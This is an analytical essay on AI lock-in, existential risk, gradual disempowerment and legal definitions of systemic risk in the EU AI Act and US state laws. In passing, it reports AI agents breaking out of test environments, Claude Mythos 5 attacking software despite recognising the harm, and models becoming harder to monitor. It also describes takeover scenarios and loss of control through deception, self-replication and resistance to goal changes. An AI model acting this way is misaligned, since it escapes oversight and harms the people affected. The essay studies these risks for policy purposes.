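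Beliefs can become locked in too, even without a censor. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) models people who learn from an AI that in turn learns from them. The critical point is (N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ = 1, where N is the number of agents and λ₁ and λ₂ measure how far people and the AI trust each other. In simulations, the group's belief converged on the truth when the product was 0.9, but settled on a falsehood every time when it was 1.1. Larger groups need less trust to reach the critical point. With 101 agents, trust of 0.1 in each direction is enough (100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1). How far real people and real models defer to each other can't be determined from simulations.

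Existential risk is a much stronger notion than irreversible change or lock-in. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2013) defined it as a threat of the premature extinction of intelligent life that originated on Earth, or of the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". Toby Ord (2020), another philosopher, focuses on humanity's extinction or an unrecoverable decline in its potential to thrive. Both definitions require the loss to be permanent and to affect the whole future of the species or its successors. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish three such endpoints: extinction, a collapse from which no viable civilization can recover, and permanent disempowerment, in which people survive, perhaps in comfort, but have lost all meaningful influence over where civilization goes and cannot realistically regain it.

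### Four cases

| Case | Can people undo it? | Does it block its own correction? | Is it existential? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | No | Nobody is left to correct it | Yes |
| A surveillance state that nobody can remove | No | Yes, it stops opponents before they organize | Only if it controls humanity's future as a whole |
| Skills lost through dependence on AI | Sometimes | Partly, as teachers and reasons to learn disappear | No, unless survival depends on them |
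| Altered norms of friendship | Perhaps not | Partly, because people stop missing the old norms | No |

The two definitions can differ even for extinction, which looks like the simplest case. Forethought guesses that if humans died out but most other mammals survived, there would be a more than 50% chance of another species eventually building a civilization. Humanity's loss would be permanent, but intelligent life from Earth might still have a good future.

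For the surveillance state, Forethought describes how a dominant power might make a constitution permanent. The power would train a highly capable AI with the goal of enforcing that constitution, and give it authority over the police and the army. It would store copies of the AI in many places and periodically reload the original to check that the working versions had not drifted. The usual limits on tyranny, such as the ruler's death and soldiers who refuse orders, would no longer apply. If this happened in one country, it would be irreversible for the people there, but the rest of humanity would still have its own future. It would become existential if that country came to dominate the world. The plan also requires an AI that reliably does what its makers intend, which no dictator could count on having after the incidents of July 2026.

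Skills can disappear because each person has a good reason to stop practicing them. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) models the benefit of a way of working as P/C + rn, where P is the quality of the result, C is the effort, n is the number of people who work the same way, and r is the gain from each additional person who does. For example, if doing a job by hand gives quality 0.9 for an effort of 3, P/C is 0.3. If delegating it to AI gives quality 0.8 for an effort of 1, P/C is 0.8, so people delegate. Later, uncaught errors lower the quality of delegated work to 0.25, and its P/C falls below the 0.3 from working by hand. But if a thousand colleagues now delegate and r is 0.001, rn adds 1 to the benefit of delegating, for a total of 1.25, while anyone who goes back to working by hand while the others delegate gets only about 0.3.

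A country can often recover a lost skill by hiring teachers from abroad or relearning it from books. The loss may be irreversible if people learn the skill only from one another and the last practitioners have died. But a society that has forgotten how to navigate by the stars or draft a contract unaided still has most of its possible futures open to it. The exception would be a skill that people would need to feed themselves if the machines stopped.

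Friendship is harder to judge. A generation that grows up with AI companions that never sulk, move away or need help might come to find human friends too demanding. *Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that this kind of cultural change is hard to notice, because culture shapes the preferences people use to judge it. People who don't miss human friendship wouldn't campaign to bring it back. Jedlička expects resistance as well as attachment, since people who feel a technology intruding on their lives often push back. Nobody has yet followed a generation from childhood to old age with such companions, so the harm is a hypothesis. If it occurred, it could be irreversible, but calling it existential would stretch the term too far, because people would still be alive, free and able to build many kinds of good future.

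### The value of waiting

Irreversibility matters to a decision because it prevents people from acting on what they learn later. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed this in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). Nobody can restore a wilderness after building on it, but an owner who preserves it can still build later, when they know more. Even a decision-maker who is indifferent to risk should therefore count the loss of that choice against building. The value of keeping a choice open is called option value.

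Suppose a country is considering whether to give every child an AI tutor and permanently close its teacher-training colleges. There is a 60% chance that this is worth +10 and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Going ahead now has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = +2. If the country can first wait to find out which case holds, and waiting loses 1 in value, it will adopt the tutors only if they are good, and the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 1 = +5.

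| Choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Adopt permanently now | +2 |
| Wait and learn the truth | +5 |
| Wait and learn nothing | +1 |
| Adopt now, and withdraw at a cost of 1 if it goes badly | +5.6 |

The gain from waiting depends on learning something during the delay. If the country merely postpones the decision, it loses 1 and faces the same odds as before. Waiting is better only when the chance that the delay will reveal the truth exceeds one in four. A trial in fifty schools might reveal effects on test scores within two years, but it would reveal little about effects on friendship that appear when the pupils are thirty.

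The example also assumes that the tutors will still be available later, that ministers will act on what they learn, and that delay loses only 1. Children who would have learned more with a tutor in the meantime don't get those years back, so waiting also causes irreversible losses. If learning is certain, waiting is still the better choice as long as it loses less than 4.

In the last row, the country adopts the tutors but keeps the colleges open. If withdrawing the tutors really means a loss of only 1, including any harm done by then, this is better than waiting, because the benefits start at once. The case for delay is therefore much weaker when people can make a change reversible. Forethought's *Better Futures* lists "explicitly temporary commitments" among ways to keep options open. An example would be a law on AI tutors that expired after five years unless parliament renewed it.

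### One overwhelming event or many smaller ones

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two routes to an existential catastrophe. Under the decisive hypothesis, an abrupt event on a huge scale causes extinction or an unrecoverable decline. The standard example is an AI far more intelligent than people that takes over the world's resources to pursue its goal of making paperclips. Ord defines a catastrophe as a single decisive event, which excludes a combination of events that is bad in sum.

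The philosopher David Thorstad doubts the argument behind most decisive scenarios (*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, 2026). Power is useful for almost any goal, but as he points out, it doesn't follow that an AI would pursue it to the point of disempowering humanity. Money is useful for most of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it. He adds that language models understand morality well, and reports that GPT-4o refused on moral grounds when he asked whether it would give everyone tumors to speed up cancer research. The UK replays weaken that part of his case, because Claude Mythos 5 often attacked even though it could identify the harm. Still, attacking a software project falls far short of trying to take permanent control of the world, and Thorstad reasonably asks for an argument that connects the two.

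Under Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until some event causes a collapse from which it can't recover. Suppose a society can withstand any shock up to size 100, and each of five disruptions removes a tenth of its remaining strength. Its limit falls to about 59 (100 × 0.9⁵), so a shock of 60 now destroys it, though it would have survived that shock after any one of the disruptions alone. If the society regains its strength between disruptions, the same five do no lasting damage.

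Kasirzadeh illustrates the hypothesis with a "perfect storm" scenario set in 2040. By then, AI has filled public debate with convincing fakes, criminals use household devices as entry points, and governments watch their citizens constantly. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth. A cyberattack then takes down power grids on three continents. Markets crash and riots follow. People no longer believe official information, so governments can't coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. The collapse is systemic in both the cascade sense and the large-scale sense.

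Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilizations have collapsed before without ending humanity, and replies that today's world is far more connected, as Covid-19 demonstrated. The pandemic is good evidence that trouble spreads quickly around the world, but poor evidence that the damage would be permanent, since economies and travel recovered. The argument still needs an explanation of why scattered populations with different resources would all fail to rebuild. Kasirzadeh answers the complaint that the theory is too complex to test by saying that the world is complex too, and proposes monitoring for early signs of instability and running simulations. Nobody has yet identified the thresholds such monitoring would need. She also uses the distinction to argue for treating social and existential risks together.

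### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a route to existential catastrophe that requires neither a collapse nor an AI that seizes power. They argue that economies and governments serve people reasonably well because people influence them deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these systems need people to do the work. That need gives people further influence, since clerks can refuse an order and workers can strike. If AI does the work, people lose the influence that comes from their labor, and their votes and purchases also have less effect.

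Companies replace workers wherever AI is cheaper or better, and companies that refuse lose business to competitors. People then earn a smaller share of total income, so their spending has less effect on what the economy produces. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people may be richer than today but control a shrinking share of resources, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs.

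**Culture.** AI produces a growing share of the articles, songs, arguments and companionship that people consume. Until now, ideas that ruined the people who held them have tended to die out with them, but AI can keep spreading such ideas because it doesn't need those people to survive. The shift can begin in ordinary work. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a paper on patterns of disempowerment in real-world AI use, considers teams of people and AI whose output reflects different values from those of people working alone. If these teams are more efficient, they will outcompete people working alone, and important work will drift away from what people value.

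Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which gives citizens leverage. If a government raises most of its revenue from AI companies and automates its offices and army, it has less reason to listen to them. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares this with countries that live on oil revenue, such as Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, and claims that most of their citizens live in abject poverty. That is plainly wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman, which are better examples of relative disempowerment because their citizens live fairly well but have little say in government. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that much depends on the institutions a country has when the money arrives.

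Each of these systems could correct the others, since voters can tax the companies and a free press can expose a bad government. But wealth also buys political influence, governments write the rules of the market, and culture affects what voters will accept. Kulveit and colleagues therefore expect that failures in one system will make the others worse, and that the loss of influence could be global and permanent. That would be an existential catastrophe by Ord's definition, even if nobody died.

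### Jobs and power so far

Evidence for the first step is mixed. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used American payroll records and found a relative fall of 13% in the employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) studied Danish workers in eleven exposed occupations and ruled out average effects of more than 1% on earnings or hours. Both findings can be true, because a company can stop hiring beginners without changing the pay or hours of its existing staff. Neither study covers the AI agents of 2026, and neither is evidence of irreversible change, since hiring can recover. But if companies stop training beginners for long enough, the economic loss will lead to a loss of skills as they run short of experts.

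The concentration of control is easier to observe. Jedlička, writing in August 2026, says that seven large American technology companies and a few others control leading AI research, with investors and government agencies behind them. He also warns that the companies' employees and suppliers could form a bloc with a strong interest in defending the industry. This market power isn't yet political power, and states still tax and regulate these companies. But the owner of a popular model can already influence what millions of people read, as Grok's sudden claims about South Africa showed in 2025. Such a model also becomes harder to give up the longer public services depend on it.

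### Everyone disempowered, or nearly everyone?

Tom Davidson argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that the most convincing versions of the theory either rely on misaligned AI or end with power concentrated among a few people. If human labor loses its value, he points out, people will still own the capital and receive the income from it, and governments can tax any wages that AI earns. In these rough notes, written after a couple of days with the paper, he guesses that a world in which AI is aligned but all humans lose power is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment.

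Defenders of the theory reply that capital is only as safe as the state that protects it, and the state is one of the systems in question. People who live entirely on investments can't replace lost savings by working, as people with jobs can. On culture, Davidson replies that people with money will still decide what sells and will copy those who flourish. This assumes that their tastes are their own, but culture largely forms tastes, so whoever produces most of it influences what customers want.

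The sharpest disagreement is over whether the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would lose control. Davidson can't see how they would if they had truthful AI advisers to warn them. Britain still collects taxes in the name of His Majesty, which is good evidence that rulers can keep their formal authority for centuries after losing real power. But it is weak evidence that they can lose power unnoticed or without a fight, since Parliament's supporters beheaded Charles I and drove out James II.

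If Davidson is right, the more likely outcome is that a small group owns and decides nearly everything. Everyone else would still be disempowered, and that could be just as permanent. His objection matters more for the choice of remedy, because people who fear a small group of owners will want competition law and limits on executive power, while those who fear that nobody will be in charge will want to keep humans involved in the work itself.

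Jedlička objects that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes matters worse, and treat people as onlookers. People have resisted new technology, as when English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812 and farm laborers broke threshing machines from 1830 to 1834. More recently, screenwriters have struck for rules on AI, and protesters have gone on hunger strike against its development. Jedlička also expects countries to diverge, which makes a uniform global outcome less likely. He suggests that the European Union may be better able than the United States to cushion job losses.

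Jedlička is right that any forecast should include resistance, which is how societies would rebuild strength between shocks in practice. But his examples give less reason to expect that resistance will succeed. The machine-breakers lost, and Jedlička concedes that their direct impact was often short-lived. The economy also still needed their labor, which later gave unions leverage because they could withhold it. Kulveit and colleagues fear that people will lose this leverage.

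Davidson adds that a gradual danger leaves time to respond, and that people will understand it far better once it has begun. This repeats the earlier argument for waiting and depends on the same assumptions. It works for falling wages, which statisticians can measure, but less well for a change in preferences that nobody experiences as a loss. It is also weaker if the people who would have to respond are losing influence in the meantime.

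### Every major technology changes society for good

A permanent effect is not enough to condemn a technology, since that standard would have ruled out writing, railways and vaccines. Printing helped to spread the ideas of the Reformation and, Jedlička suggests, plausibly contributed to the wars that followed, including the Thirty Years' War. Nobody could have returned Europe to handwritten books, but few people today wish that someone had. The eradication of smallpox is also meant to be irreversible, and its permanence is a main benefit.

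The objection is correct about irreversibility alone, but the definition of irreversible change also requires harm. Waiting is better only if the result might be bad and we might learn more about it in the meantime. If the tutors in the example were certain to be worth +10, waiting would only lose 1.

The objection doesn't cover changes that remove the means of correction, and equally permanent technologies can differ greatly in this respect. Opponents of the Reformation had printing presses too, and so did later critics of the churches and governments that used them. A surveillance state that arrests its critics before they can publish denies them that means of opposing it.

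A related argument is that history has always been in flux, so no arrangement made with AI will last either. Forethought answers that past flux doesn't rule out future stability, just as a roulette ball moves unpredictably until it settles. Much of the past flux came from rulers dying, children rejecting their parents' values and rivals invading, and advanced AI might let those in power prevent all three. That is possible, but it relies on technology that nobody has built. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”: lock-in*, a long-standing proponent of the idea that AI could make societies stable for billions of years calls it a weak point of his own argument and describes his main treatment of it as "pretty hand-wavy". Less extreme lock-in needs no such technology. A country that closes its teacher-training colleges, or lets one company run its courts and tax office, could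 have nobody left to take the work back within a decade or two.

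## Which risks count as systemic in law

The law needs a clearer boundary for systemic risk than research does, because a regulator can hardly fine a company for neglecting a risk that the law might not cover. The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, therefore defines the term. The definition matters mainly to providers of the most capable general-purpose models, who must evaluate their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

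### The definition, element by element

Under Article 3(65) of the Act, a systemic risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models. It must have a significant impact on the EU's market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, the companies between a model's provider and the people the model affects. The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025) treats these three conditions as the essential characteristics of a systemic risk.

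This is the large-scale sense of the term. Suppose a software firm builds a biased model into a hiring tool and four hundred employers buy it. The bias spreads along the value chain, but one employer's mistake doesn't cause another's.

The hardest words to interpret are "specific to". The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. On a strict reading, a risk counts only if less capable models do not pose it at all, while on a loose reading, it also counts if greater capability makes the harm more likely or worse. Recital 110, a passage in the Act's introduction, supports the loose reading because it describes systemic risks as growing with a model's capabilities and reach. The Code of Practice gives some support to the strict reading because it lists growth with capability as a separate, merely contributing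 characteristic, which would be redundant if "specific to" already meant that the risk grows with capability.

The strict reading would leave very few risks in the category. People hacked hospitals and spread election hoaxes long before chatbots existed, and weaker models already help them do both. Perhaps only the risk of a model escaping its operators' control through its own capabilities would clearly qualify.

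The market condition looks strange beside harms such as death or discrimination. The Act includes it largely because the EU based the law on its power to harmonize rules for the single market. Most large harms inside the EU would affect trade somehow, so the condition probably excludes little there, but it could matter for harm elsewhere. If a model caused a blackout in a Canadian city and had no effect in Europe, the risk would be systemic under most scholarly definitions but possibly not under this one.

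The value-chain condition fits loss of control badly. OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face from a test environment, without passing through any customer's product. A model that copied itself to outside computers could do all its harm without spreading through the chain of suppliers and buyers. The Code nevertheless requires every provider following its safety chapter to assess the risk of loss of control.

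### The threshold of 10²⁵ operations

Testing capabilities is slow and open to dispute, so the Act also uses a proxy. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps, such as an addition or a multiplication).

A common estimate of training computation is 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (fragments of words) it learns from. A model with 100 billion parameters that trains on 15 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the threshold. Training on two trillion more tokens would put it above the threshold. Meta reported 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations for the largest version of Llama 3.1, its 2024 model, which is nearly four times the threshold.

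A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that a model will meet it. The provider may argue that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. One criterion is reach, which the Act presumes to be high once a model is available to 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The Commission could therefore designate a model with modest capabilities that half of Europe's hospitals use, though the risk would still have to be "specific to" high-impact capabilities.

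The threshold is useful because a company can calculate before training whether a model will cross it. But the number is fixed, while the definition refers to the most advanced models, which change over time. By June 2025 the research group Epoch AI had counted more than thirty models above 10²⁵ operations, and they can't all have been among the most advanced. The threshold can also miss capable models. If training methods became three times as efficient each year, matching a model that had needed 10²⁵ operations would take only about 1.1 × 10²⁴ two years later, and the new model would fall outside the presumption.

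The Commission can change the threshold without a new law, but no change seems to have taken effect. In an open letter summarized in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), three civil society groups complained that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify these claims, including how much computation a company used.

### Where Recital 110 got its list

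Courts use recitals to interpret an act's articles, although recitals do not create duties themselves. Recital 110 of the AI Act gives two groups of examples of systemic risk, neither of which mentions the environment. The first contains major accidents; disruption of critical sectors; harm to public health and safety, to democratic processes, and to public and economic security; and illegal, false or discriminatory content. The second contains risks identified by "international approaches", ranging from weapons of mass destruction to bias.

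Most of the international group comes from the G7's Hiroshima Process, in which seven large economies and the EU agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in October 2023. The recital follows the G7 wording closely, even repeating its missing comma in "design acquisition". The G7 list expanded on one from July 2023, when seven American AI companies promised the White House that they would test for biological and chemical risks, cyber capabilities, the effects of tool use, self-replication, and societal risks such as bias. The G7 added threats to democratic values and the risk of a chain reaction that could affect "an entire city, an entire domain activity or an entire community".

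The first item in the international group includes the phrase "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". This matches a sentence in the Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries and the EU adopted at the British AI safety summit in November 2023. The phrase is not in the G7's list of risks.

The EU's drafters also cut the G7's reminder that offensive cyber capabilities can be useful for defense. They dropped its reference to non-state actors from the passage on weapons, so the recital applies equally to a government's weapons program and a terrorist's.

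This history helps explain why the list is so mixed. The companies and the G7 listed what developers should test for, and a test plan can contain unrelated items as long as each is worth testing. The EU then used the same items to illustrate a legal term. Their appearing together on that list is therefore weak evidence that the risks have anything else in common.

### Four versions of the Code

The Act leaves the details to a code of practice. Independent experts drafted the code in 2024 and 2025, with comments from nearly a thousand companies, researchers and other participants. Its treatment of discrimination changed from version to version.

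The first draft, from November 2024, named six types of systemic risk: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, the automation of AI research, persuasion and manipulation, and large-scale discrimination. The second draft, a month later, separated systemic risks from an optional list of "additional risks for consideration". It kept large-scale illegal discrimination as a systemic risk but put many other threats to fundamental rights on the optional list. In March 2025 the third draft moved discrimination to that list too.

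Civil society groups protested that the experts had made assessing risks to fundamental rights voluntary. Reporters Without Borders, which defends press freedom, left the process because the draft neglected threats to reliable information. Several lawmakers who had negotiated the AI Act told Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, in a letter that a code could not narrow what the legislators had agreed.

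Some companies objected for the opposite reason. Meta refused to sign the final version, published on July 10, 2025, because it thought the Code went beyond the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. xAI, the maker of Grok, signed only the safety and security chapter, the one about systemic risk.

### How providers identify systemic risks

The final Code of Practice has two tracks. On one, a provider must always assess four specified systemic risks:

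- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.** The model makes attacks or accidents with such materials easier or more damaging.
- **Loss of control.** Possible causes include deception, self-replication and a model's resistance to changes in its goals.
- **Cyber offence.** The model enables large-scale, sophisticated attacks, for example by finding security flaws automatically.
- **Harmful manipulation.** The model enables someone to distort the beliefs or behavior of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

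On the other track, the provider must search for further risks of five broad types: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It must draw on the Code's examples, which include discrimination, privacy, public mental health, the environment, the welfare of non-humans, democratic processes, the concentration of power, and intimate images made without consent. The provider lists risks that might be systemic, using incidents, near misses and what it knows about similar models. It then analyzes their nature and sources and decides which are systemic.

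The protesters thus won a requirement that providers consider risks such as discrimination, but a provider can end the assessment if it concludes that discrimination by its model is not systemic. It can't exclude a specified risk this way.

To guide the decision, the Code adds six contributing characteristics to the three essential ones:

- The risk grows with the model's capabilities or appears only among the most advanced models.
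- It grows with the model's reach.
- It can materialize faster than people can respond.
- It can trigger other systemic risks or chain reactions.
- The damage is permanent, or takes extraordinary effort to repair.
- A few actors or events can cause disproportionate harm.

A risk does not need all six, and the Code sets no minimum number. Cascades and irreversibility, two of the four scholarly criteria of Hacker and colleagues, are therefore only supporting considerations in the Code. A slow, reversible harm with no knock-on effects can be systemic in law if it meets the three essential conditions.

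The Code also lists 14 capabilities, 10 tendencies of models and 13 further factors, such as access to tools, as sources of risk. The tendencies include hallucination and discriminatory bias, so a provider can examine both as possible causes of risk even if it decides that neither is itself a systemic risk.

The Code's drafters placed the items from Recital 110 in very different parts of the text:

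| Item in Recital 110 | International origin | Main place in the final Code |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse and loss of control | Bletchley Declaration | Control is a specified risk; misuse runs through several |
| Weapons of mass destruction | G7 | Specified risk |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | G7 | Specified risk |
| Tool use and control of physical systems | G7 | Source of risk |
| Self-replication | G7 | Source of risk, mainly for loss of control |
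| Bias and discrimination | G7 | Example for the provider's own search |
| Disinformation and harm to privacy | G7 | Examples for the search; manipulation is a specified risk |
| Chain reactions | G7 | Contributing characteristic |

The table also shows that the recital mixes harms with their causes. It includes self-replication, which harms nobody by itself, and chain reactions, which are a way for harm to spread. The Code, which interprets the recital, mostly separates the two.

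### Discrimination, hallucination and environmental damage

Hacker and colleagues argue that large-scale discrimination, hallucination and environmental damage can all be systemic risks under the Act. The answers differ by condition.

| | Specific to high-impact capabilities | Significant impact on the EU market | Spreads along the value chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Disputed, since older and weaker models are biased too | Likely if many lenders or employers use the model | Yes, products inherit the bias |
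| Hallucination | Disputed, since errors become rarer but more believable | Likely if people rely on it in medicine, law or finance | Yes, products repeat the errors |
| Environmental damage | Partly, since the largest training runs use the most energy | Plausible through energy prices and climate damage | Indirectly, as each new product adds demand |

Environmental damage may be the risk most closely linked to capability and least linked to the value chain. Developers have obtained many high-impact capabilities by using more computation, which takes electricity. But everyday use also consumes electricity, including the use of small models that are not advanced. The emissions come from data centers and power stations, so they do not pass from seller to buyer as a biased score does.

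Opponents of the broad reading argue that, legally, a harm that older and weaker models can also cause is not specific to the most advanced ones. They add that duties covering only the few frontier providers would leave most of the problem unaddressed and distract those providers from dangers that no one else can address. Other laws also apply to these harms, including rules on data protection, equal treatment and high-risk uses of AI.

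Relying on other laws is sound in principle, but some of their requirements do not apply yet. The AI Act will require certain users of high-risk systems to assess the impact on fundamental rights before they start using them, but, as Uuk notes, only from December 2, 2027.

A bigger difficulty is that the argument about weaker models also counts against risks on the specified list. If discrimination is not a systemic risk because weaker models also pose it, then manipulation is at least doubtful, since developers can train small models to persuade too. The same is true of cyberattacks, which people can carry out with cheap open models.

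A middle reading would count only the harm that advanced capabilities add. Suppose criminals using weak models defraud 1,000 people a year, and the best models would let them defraud 1,200. The strict reading excludes this fraud because criminals can also commit it with weak models. A very loose reading counts all 1,200 victims, while the middle reading counts the additional 200. The middle reading applies the same test to discrimination and manipulation, so whether either counts depends on evidence of how much harm advanced capabilities add.

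On the evidence so far, the legal definition would probably exclude much discrimination but include some, because some forms of bias seem to grow with a model's size. In the examples of the five lenders and the ten hospitals, much of the harm came from sharing a model, regardless of how capable it was. A shared failure that would shut every emergency department in a region could fall outside the definition if the model's capabilities were ordinary enough.

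Intimate images are an awkward case for the Code. They are on its list of examples, and xAI signed the relevant chapter, so it had to consider them for Grok. But weaker models can make them too, so on a strict reading xAI could have concluded that the risk was not systemic. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation of Grok's images under the EU's law on online platforms, which applies however advanced the model is.

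### A protein model outside the definition

ESM3, a biology model, falls on the other side of the boundary. It was trained on 2.78 billion natural proteins and can generate new ones. Hayes, Rao and colleagues used it to design a working fluorescent protein that shared only 58% of its sequence with the closest known one (*Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model*, 2025). They estimated that a protein so different would have taken more than 500 million years to evolve naturally.

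ESM3's ability to design harmless fluorescent proteins might also help someone design a toxin. Its developers evidently took this possibility seriously, because they removed data on viruses and certain dangerous agents before training the version they released openly. But the design of a fluorescent protein doesn't show whether ESM3 would give real help to an attacker, who would also need materials, a laboratory and experience.

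The AI Act's rules on systemic risk most likely do not apply to ESM3. Training the largest version took 1.07 × 10²⁴ operations, about a tenth of the Act's threshold for presuming systemic risk. More fundamentally, the rules cover only general-purpose models, and ESM3 is probably not one, because it does many things with proteins but little else. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines use two rough signs of generality: training with more than 10²³ operations, and the ability to generate language, images or video. ESM3 easily meets the first criterion but not the second.

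By contrast, a 2023 American executive order set a reporting threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousandth of its threshold for other models. ESM3 exceeded the lower threshold about tenfold. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

The EU's approach takes some account of such models, because the Code of Practice lists access to tools and to other AI models among the sources of systemic risk. If a general-purpose agent could operate ESM3 for a user who knew no biology, the agent's provider would have to consider what the two could do together. ESM3's developer would still have no such duty, although it would know far more about the protein model than the agent's provider.

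### Online platforms, California and New York

The AI Act took much of its language from the EU's Digital Services Act (2022), which regulates online platforms. That law applies its strictest duties to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. They must assess systemic risks in four categories:

- the spread of illegal content
- harm to fundamental rights
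- harm to public debate, elections and public security
- gender-based violence, and harm to public health, minors and people's physical and mental well-being

The Digital Services Act doesn't define "systemic risk" beyond these categories. The law covers a platform because of its size, and the categories determine which risks the platform must examine. This avoids the argument about weaker models, since nobody has to show that harassment is specific to large platforms. But the law would not cover a dangerous model that only a few hundred people used.

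American states have chosen a narrower concept, catastrophic risk. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, evading its developer's or user's control, or acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft.

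The single-incident rule excludes harm that builds up across separate incidents, however large the total. If a model caused a thousand unrelated frauds of $2 million each, the damage would be $2 billion, but no single fraud would come close to the threshold. Mass discrimination would not meet the casualty test or involve any of the listed causes, and neither would most election manipulation, even if it changed the government.

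The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 covered "critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. The harm had to come through a weapon of mass destruction, or through a model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime for a person. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing with lawmakers on amendments that brought it close to California's law.

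| Law | What brings a company under it | Loss of control | Mass discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, with the Code | High-impact capabilities, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Always assessed | Considered, but the provider may find it not systemic |
| Digital Services Act | 45 million monthly users in the EU | Only through its effects on the platform's service | Yes, as harm to fundamental rights |
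| SB 53 | A model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Yes, if one incident could be catastrophic | No |
| RAISE Act, as passed in 2025 | Large developers of the most computation-heavy models | Yes, if it could cause critical harm through a crime or weapon | No |

The American definitions are easier to apply because a court can count deaths and dollar losses. The risks they cover also look more alike, since they are sudden, severe and traceable to a particular model. But the definitions leave out most of the harms to democracy, rights and social life that the European term covers.

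### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained its powers over providers of general-purpose models on August 2, 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million.

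The AI Office, the Commission department responsible for these rules, has a small staff for this task. In June, Agence Europe reported that 40 of its 140 people worked on AI safety. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the powers took effect, according to Stan.

On August 24 the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Providers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions about their duties, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose firm represents such companies. In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Virkkunen said the Commission wanted to know how providers prevent people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Only some of the most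 advanced developers received these questions, because the Commission was already in close contact with others. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright, a separate duty unrelated to systemic risk.

The next requests concerned loss of control. On October 9, the European Commission convened a special meeting of its scientific panel about such incidents. That month, the AI Office questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's break-ins after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to the Euronews report cited by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. In November, Uuk summarized a further round of requests, in which the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

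Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that, according to Bloomberg's sources, formal proceedings could begin in December or January. On the record, the Commission confirmed only that it was assessing OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies.

A case would test whether the AI Act covers a model still in the laboratory. The Act does not apply to research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and lawyers cited by Constantin think this exempts the incidents. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, calls the Act "product legislation" and sees no clear consensus on how its powers apply to unreleased models (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). But the Commission told Soares that the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks begins with a model's large pre-training run and lasts until the model is retired.

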